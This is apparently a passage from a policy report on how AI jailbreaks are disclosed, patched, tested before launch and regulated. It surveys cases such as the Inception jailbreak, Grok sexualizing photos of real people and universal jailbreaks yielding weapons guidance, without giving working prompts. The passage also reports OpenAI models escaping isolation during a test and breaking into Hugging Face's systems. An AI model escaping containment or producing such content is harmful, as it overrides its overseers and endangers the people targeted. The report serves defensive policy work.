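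The marginal-harm argument still has some merit, because a determined abuser can use another tool. But many people will do something only if it is easy. Other tools already existed when Grok's public account posted large numbers of sexualized images of women on X at the start of the year. Grok made such images easier to create and published them to an audience, and a comparison of technical ability would not account for either.

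A scale for images could keep ease of weaponization and discoverability, since both affect how many people will misuse a product. It could replace capability gain with a score for harm to the person pictured, based on whether they are identifiable, whether they are a child, how degrading the picture is and whether the product publishes it automatically. Breadth could measure how many people a user could target, which is nearly everyone if an ordinary photograph is enough. On this scale, the plain requests that worked on Grok in January would rate near the top, although they required no jailbreak and gave nobody a new ability.

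## How bypasses are reported and disclosed

A company has to be told about a jailbreak before it can score or patch it. Ordinary software has a long-established process for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company and agrees to keep quiet for a limited period, known as an embargo, while the company writes a fix. Afterwards the finder or the company publishes the details, so that users know they need the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. This time limit stops a company from ignoring a report indefinitely. If a flaw affects several companies, or a company doesn't answer, a coordinator can step in, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

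Embargoes are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, not jailbreaks of its own models. The company has been giving the software's owners 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will give them 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, and will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Once a patch is available, it will wait another 30 days before sharing full technical details. Anthropic says a flaw one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so nobody can count on it staying secret for 90 days.

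### Why jailbreaks fit the routine badly

In ordinary software, an outsider can usually compare the code before and after a fix. A chatbot has no single faulty line to compare, and the industry has no agreed test that a fix is complete. When a company marks a jailbreak "resolved," it may mean only that it has blocked the reported prompt.

According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, a security researcher told Anthropic about two jailbreaks that worked on its chatbot Claude, and the company marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of them and reportedly found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic didn't answer further reports. If this account is right, Claude's protection failed even against the original prompts, but the account doesn't show whether the fix never worked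 or a newer model lost it. Anthropic could have found out by rerunning the prompts when it closed the report and again before each new release.

A jailbreak can also affect many companies at once. The one in the Greek report is called Inception, and CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had described a jailbreak of that name, which used a fictional setting and worked on eight AI services with almost identical wording. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25. The first five therefore had 50 days to respond before publication, but X had only 17.

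CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But among its entries for seven companies, only DeepSeek's includes a statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six as "Unknown" and published no test of any company's fix. Coordination got the warning to many companies, but the public still couldn't tell which products were safe.

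Without a coordinator, the finder has to contact every company. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each. Two researchers at Ben-Gurion University, Rokach and Fire, reported a universal jailbreak to several leading chatbot companies and called the responses "often inadequate", according to Tech.co's *Study*. Futurism reported that the technique still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery, which is longer than any of the usual embargoes.

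### What companies accept

In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, reviewed how people who find jailbreaks can report them. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for doing so.

| Company and channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, no confidentiality agreement, no payment |
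| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | By application, confidentiality agreement, up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Private programme, confidentiality agreement, $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Excludes general content-policy bypasses, but may consider flaws that lead directly to user harm | By application |
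| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | None in their security programmes | Google has feedback tools in its products, and SpaceXAI has an email address |

Anthropic's two programmes have almost opposite rules on disclosure. Anthropic set up the cyber programme after Fable 5's return and invited security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic gives them free access to a version of its latest model for testing and pays them according to an internal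 grading scheme.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the outside pressure on Anthropic after the withdrawal of Fable 5. This pressure probably explains the timing, but the subjects differ too. Many cybersecurity defenders can use a published finding to protect their own systems, while few people outside government and specialist laboratories can do anything useful with a biological weapons jailbreak.

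Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have no safe way to tell a developer about a weapons jailbreak. This seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a public form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats as of January 2026. The form may have been a poor route, because on that page the company promised neither a reply nor a deadline for a fix.

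OpenAI has raised the top reward in its private programme from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a bounty for one model, GPT-5.5, into a continuing one that covers GPT-5.6 and later models. Its other scheme is much less useful to jailbreakers because it excludes bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes the company as saying more bluntly that jailbreaks are out of scope and that it periodically runs private bounties instead.

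Specialised programmes leave some ordinary content uncovered. Neither of Anthropic's two, for example, covers sexual material. Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that older Claude models still on sale would produce explicit sexual content despite the company's rules, and that the researcher who raised this apparently got no real answer.

SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs people with concerns about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

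### Google's reply

Google has said that it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. One lets a user mark an answer as unsafe, but offers no acknowledgement or way to follow up. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, where Google says that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Both are for reporting a particular answer, so neither has a place to explain a technique that works on thousands of requests.

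Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that fixes must take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' laboratory results support them, although attackers in that test couldn't adapt to the patch. Google has a stronger case if it means that fixing the underlying weakness takes long, since most patches leave that weakness in place. But a slow repair is no reason to refuse the report. Some ordinary software also takes a long time to fix, and in those cases Anthropic agrees a longer timetable with the owner. Until a fix is ready, a company that knows about a jailbreak can watch for people using it.

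Google's exclusion also covers only one of the four kinds of prompt attack that its bounty programme for AI flaws recognises, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The programme accepts the other three. It sends attacks that produce forbidden content, which are what most people mean by jailbreaks, to other channels.

### Secrecy and its costs

There are good reasons to keep a dangerous jailbreak secret until the company has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Secrecy can also be justified after a fix. If variants of the patched jailbreak still work, publishing the original gives attackers a starting point. Other companies' models may also not have been patched.

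These reasons support keeping prompts and dangerous answers confidential, but they are much weaker grounds for stopping a researcher from telling a government or another affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the bounty agreements restrict both kinds of disclosure. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and it is unclear under either company's terms whether a researcher may warn a second developer. If that is forbidden, paying a bounty for a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could leave the other four exposed.

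Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The agreements would also make exceptions for governments and other companies with the same flaw. This seems a reasonable compromise, though even a general description could save a skilled attacker some time.

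Strict terms may also push researchers away from official channels. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and reviewed the Fable 5 report, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Many jailbreakers post their discoveries on X instead, where attackers can read them before the company has a patch. Anthropic has warned that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

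The companies also grade the reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each company to publish its criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument about liability is more speculative. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents its models' risks may be creating evidence for a later negligence suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may therefore prefer not to acknowledge reports. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, although it later backed away. The testimony shows that liability worries the company, but it doesn't establish that this worry is why any particular report went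 unanswered. An overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered, and ignoring a report may not protect a company, because the unanswered email could be evidence that it knew about a danger.

### Standard reports and safe harbour

The idea of adapting software disclosure to AI is a few years old. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that policymakers relied too heavily on periodic audits and had no structured way to handle problems that users find after release.

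In 2025, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a standard flaw report. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report would state how often relevant prompts produce the forbidden output. This would help prove that a fix worked. If a finder reports that a jailbreak worked on 30 of 50 attempts, the company has a baseline to test against, which a single screenshot would not provide. "Resolved" could then mean a stated number of failures in a new set of attempts.

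The same group asked for safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish researchers who test its products in good faith and follow agreed rules. Trying to get forbidden answers from a chatbot usually breaks its terms of use, so a researcher who tries could lose an account or face a legal threat. More than 30 prominent researchers backed the proposal, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. HackerOne, which had taken part in the workshop behind the proposal, also supported it in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

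Progress on safe harbour has been limited. Many companies promise it to people who report ordinary security flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in August 2026 that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because the companies' security programmes often exclude them.

### FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse

Reporting tools have advanced further. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The shortest form, OpenAI's for security flaws, had seven fields, and the longest, from the American research nonprofit MITRE, had 53. Most didn't ask for details that developers need to reproduce a problem, such as the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder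 had already disclosed the flaw publicly, though people who receive reports said this was critical for deciding which to handle first.

The researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one set of answers into a standard report for many recipients. Reporters first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for a researcher who wants to report it, so the tool directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. Other reporters fill in six to 30 fields. They can download the report or choose who should receive it, and the tool doesn't store a copy.

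Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, could remove most of that work, but when they released it on July 1 it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody had yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

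One of its connections is to CERT/CC, whose experts will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software, which would let people discussing different products refer to the same jailbreak. CERT/CC can't make a company fix a flaw.

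Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and warn every affected company and government body at the same time. After an embargo, it would help the people who found the jailbreaks publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the companies, and release figures on how many each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to share information about such flaws, but outsiders can't see how much they use it.

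No clearinghouse for AI flaw reports exists yet. Recent US federal initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A bill from Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer would have NIST write standards for flaw reports and keep a central database, according to an article reposted by traeai. The article also warns that a reporting scheme may attract many trivial reports. A clearinghouse would therefore need enough expert staff to pick out the serious ones, and companies that fund it shouldn't control how reports are graded.

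### When the law requires a report

Laws in California and the European Union require companies to report some incidents, but both are mainly about harm that has already happened.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers a catastrophe that has caused harm, and a death or injury that results from stolen model weights or a loss of control over the model. It also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That last case requires no injury, but it doesn't describe a jailbreak, in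 which the user deceives the model. A researcher's demonstration that hurts nobody therefore seems to fall outside the law, however dangerous the model's answers are.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A harmless demonstration of a bypass probably doesn't qualify, but a bypass that produced a sexualized picture of a real person might, because it could breach that person's rights.

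Other definitions are broader. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, so a jailbreak that breaks a company's rules could count. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further in practice. Its entry *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) lists a security company's demonstration under incidents and hazards because the model had produced harmful instructions. The entry creates no legal duty, and the OECD says material in the monitor doesn't represent its official views.

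A company can thus learn of a universal jailbreak, patch it badly and have no clear duty under either law to tell the authorities if nobody has been harmed. Legislators could close this gap without making companies report every successful prompt. For example, they could require companies to report only universal jailbreaks that give detailed help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and to file a second report once an independent tester has checked the fix.

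### Why outsiders can't calculate how often patches hold

Companies don't publish lists of the bypasses they have patched, and confidentiality agreements keep even resolved cases secret in the areas where failure could do the most damage. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

The known cases can't show how often patches fail. Suppose companies patch 200 bypasses in a year, and outsiders learn the outcomes of ten patches, six of which failed. The failure rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 3%, if every other patch held, to 98%, if every other patch failed. Counting the known failures more carefully would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the other 190 patches.

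Publishing how long companies take to fix bypasses would help, but those times could mislead on their own. Suppose one company blocks each reported prompt within two days, but a new variant appears every ten days. Another takes 20 days to write a patch that also stops the variants. The first company would report an average of two days and look ten times faster, even though its users would keep bypassing the guardrails. Companies should therefore publish each time with the number of attempts in the retest, the share that used new variants, and the result of repeating the test on the next model.

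A clearinghouse could run these tests because it would already hold the prompts, and it could publish the totals without revealing any technique. It would also have to report how many fixes it hadn't tested. The figures would still cover only reported bypasses, not those that people keep to themselves or sell.

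## Who should test before launch, and for how long

If variants of an attack still work after most patches, a company needs to find serious faults before launch, while it can still change the product or hold it back. But if users always find bypasses that testers missed, longer testing delays the launch without preventing much, and the company should spend more on quick repairs.

A company fixes a fault found before launch with the same methods it would use afterwards, so variants of an attack can get past that fix too, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. Finding the fault early mainly gives the company more options, because it can retrain the model, remove a feature or cancel the release before anyone relies on it. Even a quick repair after launch comes too late for someone whose picture a user has already sexualized and shared.

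### The reports of shrinking test periods

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week in 2024, according to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal republished. A member of the team responsible said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Another source said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff, Futurism reported.

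OpenAI has also told the OECD that more than 100 outside red-teamers, working in 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. Both accounts can be true, because the single week covered one set of formal tests and the red-teamers worked on unfinished versions. Early testing is useful for judging a model's abilities, because if a version falls far short of a dangerous ability, a little more training probably won't produce it. Early testing is less useful for judging guardrails, which a company may still be changing in the last weeks before launch.

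The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI's reply did not settle how long testers had. A spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

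The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of effort. Fifty testers can do more in a week than two can in three months, and automated tests have made some of the work much faster since 2023. OpenAI could have answered its critics better by publishing the number of tester-hours, the versions tested and the changes it made after the last test.

### Effort before launch and discoveries afterwards

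The companies described much larger efforts in 2026. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its guardrails. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model in a bug bounty. Even so, Amazon's report of a bypass reached US officials two days after the launch.

Anthropic had concentrated on universal jailbreaks and expected minor bypasses to remain, so this doesn't show that the testing was wasted. But 1,000 hours is a fairly weak test even for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that average rate, 1,000 hours of testing would find none about 76% of the time. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have reported no successes.

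OpenAI spent 700,000 processor-hours on automated search for GPT-5.6, which would have taken a single processor about 80 years. The four private red-teaming firms got access on June 3, 36 days before OpenAI published its safety report. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks before launch. FAR.AI's toolkit found none, according to results published later in July, but users may have found some and kept them secret.

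The opposite happened with the viral prompt that got past ChatGPT's image guardrails, which spread within weeks of OpenAI's published tests. Finding it took many people trying odd requests, but no specialist knowledge. Experts working for weeks seem better at finding jailbreaks that take skill, while the public is better at finding strange prompts that no expert would think to write.

The rate at which testers find new jailbreaks is a better guide to when testing should stop than the number of days spent. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round, so it would probably have found more with another month.

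### Tester-hours and user-hours

An invented example shows when longer testing helps. Suppose 50 testers work 40 hours a week for five weeks, a total of 10,000 hours. On launch day, ten million people use the product for 12 minutes each, or two million hours. If users spend 0.5% of that time trying to get round the guardrails, they put in 10,000 hours of attacks in one day, as many as the testers did in five weeks.

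Whether five more weeks of testing would help depends on how hard each bypass is to find. The results below assume that testers and users are equally skilled and that discoveries happen at a constant rate.

| Average hours needed to find the bypass | Chance that testers find it in five weeks | Chance in ten weeks | Average time for users to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 2.4 hours |
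| 10,000 | 63% | 86% | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 10% | 18% | 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 100 days |

Doubling the length of the test from five weeks to ten helps most with the 10,000-hour bypass. Five weeks is plenty of time to find the easiest bypass, but even ten is far too short for the hardest, so the company will need to repair that one after launch. Real testers should do better than these figures because they know more than most users. If one hour of expert work is worth ten ordinary hours, the same 50 people would have a 63% chance of finding the 100,000-hour bypass in five weeks. Hiring better testers, or showing them more of the system, can therefore help more than delaying the launch.

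### Who employs the testers

A company's own staff can start earliest and know the system best, but they work for managers who want to launch. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends guardrails, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit oversight.

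Many companies document even less internal scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. The scores cover only what companies had written down, so some may do more in practice.

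Internal staff can also misjudge what needs watching. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

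Outside firms bring new methods. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The four firms that attacked GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on many earlier launches, so they already knew its rules and systems. A long relationship also gives a firm a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Nothing suggests that these firms held anything back, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of what they found, because the safety report doesn't name the firms or list their individual findings.

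In November 2026 OpenAI announced a newer arrangement that deals with some of these problems. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and guardrails from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The publication rules matter most to outsiders, because an assessor who can publish an unwelcome result has an independence that a contractor who reports only to the client lacks.

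OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A competitor has the skill to test a rival's models and no wish to flatter them, though it may exaggerate their faults. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that the companies compared notes because no single research team could explore every useful test.

Government institutes have no product to sell, and AISI's results suggest they can be the most effective testers. But AISI depends on companies agreeing to share their models.

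Automated attackers are easy to rerun after every fix, but they are only as independent as the people who choose their methods. AISI reported in November 2026 that one such choice, the policy an attacker follows, can make tests misleading when they evaluate systems that monitor AI models for misbehaviour. A company that tests a chatbot's guardrails with its own attacker could be misled in the same way.

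After launch, the work passes to the people who sort incoming reports. Anthropic's round-the-clock team, set up after the Fable 5 dispute, should shorten the time between a report and a decision, which matters most when a jailbreak spreads over a weekend. The team will save little time if nobody on duty can change a classifier. Because the team works for Anthropic, a researcher who disagrees with its decision still has nowhere to appeal.

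### The strain of testing for abuse

Someone who tests for violent and sexual content has to look at whatever gets through. Content moderators do similar work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. Red-teaming may be harder in one respect, because a red-teamer has to imagine the abuse, ask for it and keep refining the request until the guardrail fails, whereas a moderator reviews what other people have made.

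This affects how long a company can reasonably test. If it doubles the test period without hiring anyone, the same people see about twice as much disturbing material, and exhausted testers may become less inventive. The company can rotate testers between subjects, limit their daily hours, blur images by default and offer counselling. Automated attackers can do much of the repetitive work, but people still need to check a sample of the automatic grades.

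Confidentiality can make the strain worse. Some bounty agreements make every prompt and answer confidential, so testers may not know whether they can discuss them with a therapist. A one-sentence exception for therapy would solve that. Bounty hunters also work alone and usually have no employer to support them, so a company that relies on them for this material should offer them the same help it gives its staff.

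### What governments can ask for

US policy on access before release has developed quickly. On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the approach behind it. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security. Officials would also get the guardrails, so they could attack the product the public would use. Anthropic's technical staff would work with them. The promise is voluntary and sets no minimum number of days.

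Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep it. Bove points out that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models threatened the company's plans to sell shares to the public. But early contact doesn't guarantee agreement, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. Access will prevent another late dispute only if the evaluators have time to attack the finished guardrails and both sides agree beforehand what result would delay a release.

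European and Californian law relies more on documents that the companies write. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, commits the company to modeling severe risks before deployment and using what it learns from monitoring afterwards. California makes large developers publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break their own rules, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

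Company policies commonly state when and how often evaluations should take place, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But a company that promises only to test before deployment could keep that promise with an afternoon of testing. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. The median policy scored 18%, while a company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would have scored 54%, so much stronger commitments were possible at the time.

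### Staged release and minimum periods

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's current process, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The model and its guardrails have to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

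OpenAI runs the model in isolation during research. Before staff can use it for ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get round security limits, replays records of past programming sessions to see how it behaves, and adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and repeats its automated attacks on the most advanced models. At this stage, outside organisations also test the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the warnings its monitors raised while staff were using the model.

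Gradual release has exposed faults that formal tests missed. OpenAI gave some staff a model built for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure and paused access. It then turned those failures into new tests and improved the model before restoring limited use. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Staff use is a much better test of a model's own misbehaviour than of deliberate misuse. Few employees will ask the office chatbot to remove the clothes from a photo of a stranger, and vetted security experts with early access are unlikely to either. A company has to release the product to some ordinary users to learn how they get round a guardrail.

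In the invented example, a release to 1% of users would produce 100 hours of attacks a day, so the 1,000-hour bypass would take ten days on average to appear instead of 2.4 hours. But if the repair then took two days, users would spend only about 200 hours attacking the unrepaired product, compared with 20,000 after a full release. A small first stage therefore limits the damage from a slow repair, though it needs to last long enough for users to find the bypass.

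A fixed minimum testing period is easy for outsiders to check, and a manager can't shorten it to meet a launch date. But 30 days would be excessive for a small update and possibly too short for a model with new abilities, and a company could wait out the period while hardly testing at all. A minimum number of independent tester-hours on the finished product would be harder to evade. After a late fix, a shorter retest of the changed part would work better than restarting the whole count, which would give companies a reason to leave problems found late unfixed.

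Longer testing before release also carries some risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running with reduced guardrails so that OpenAI could measure their full cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A longer test of that kind gives a dangerous model more time to escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing the most advanced training, well before release.

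Most chatbots and image generators should probably get a short, guaranteed period of independent testing and then a gradual release. Models that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks should be tested for longer. Testing and gradual release are each useful only if the company will act on a bad result. OpenAI did so in September, when it halted the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, names the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

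### The pressure of competition

A company that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July, Bove described Anthropic and OpenAI as in a tight race to list their shares, which made a delay more expensive for both. According to the Sun Journal, William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, had already complained of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to meet launch dates. He left before GPT-4o launched, so his remark describes a wider pattern rather than that week of tests.

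Some safety policies openly take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause more defensible than a simple right to match the least careful rival, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The company began rewriting the policy in August 2026, so the clause may not survive.

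Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one company cuts its testing from eight weeks to six. A second can then cut to six without adding much risk by comparison, and the first can use the second's cut to justify going down to four. Each cut looks small, but the first company has now halved its testing, which would be clear if it measured risk against a fixed standard.

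A legal minimum for testing would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would have to wait too. Anthropic wants strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers. In October, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen public institutions that evaluate models before release, and to change the incentives that push companies to move too fast. Such rules could also protect large companies from small competitors, few of which could pay for 700,000 hours of processor time. Regulators can limit that effect by tying the amount of testing to a model's abilities and number of users, and by providing testers.

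An experiment could show how much an extra month of testing helps. Companies now release enough minor versions that regulators could randomly assign some to two weeks of independent testing and others to six, with the same plan for gradual release and repair. Testers would log the hours of testing before each discovery, and an outside group would count the serious bypasses in the first 90 days after launch. If the six-week versions had far fewer, a longer minimum testing period would be worth requiring. If both groups did equally badly, the money for extra testing would be better spent on the repair team.

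## What pre-release tests should cover

Extra weeks of testing help little if testers spend them on the wrong part of the product. The ways earlier guardrails and fixes failed are the best guide to what testers should try.

| What to test | Failure that points to it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole product, including memory, image editing and tools | Altered stored instructions got past ChatGPT's image guardrails, and Grok's app still made sexualized pictures after X restricted its public account | Strong |
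| Variants that the people who build the fix have not seen | Reworded versions of the viral ChatGPT prompt still worked after OpenAI's fix | Strong |
| Repeated attempts | Some sexualized pictures got past ChatGPT's output filter after enough tries | Strong |
| Harms outside biology and cyberattack | Grok undressed strangers in response to plain requests | Strong |
| Techniques that already work on rival products | The viral prompt also worked on Grok, about a month after Mindgard examined it on ChatGPT | Strong |
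| Long conversations | AISI extended a Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to long tasks within days | Moderate |
| Several languages | None of the well-known failed fixes is known to have depended on language | Weaker |

Testing the model alone would have missed several of these failures, as well as the software error in Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, advised the US government to recommend that red teams work in realistic deployment settings and learn common ways to bypass guardrails.

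Jailbreaks known to work on rivals' models are the easiest to test, because the prompts already exist. Testing for other harms is more work, but skipping it makes a company's safety report misleading. Davies describes models that look robust in a report focused on a few protected subjects, but users quickly post toxic answers from these models on social media.

The case for testing long conversations would be stronger if someone had tried the same patch in short and long ones. The case for testing in several languages rests mainly on the theoretical point that safety training covers fewer languages than general training does. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested seven models, including two image generators, with standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks and prompts in several languages. It found that safety varied widely across models and types of test,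 which is a good reason to report results for each type separately, though it doesn't show that patches fail in other languages.

### What OpenAI reports for ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published on September 8, 2026, covers part of this list. OpenAI tested the full chain of image checks with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. It compared two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, with ChatGPT Images 2.0. A forbidden image would have reached the user in 1.09% of attempts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with the older model.

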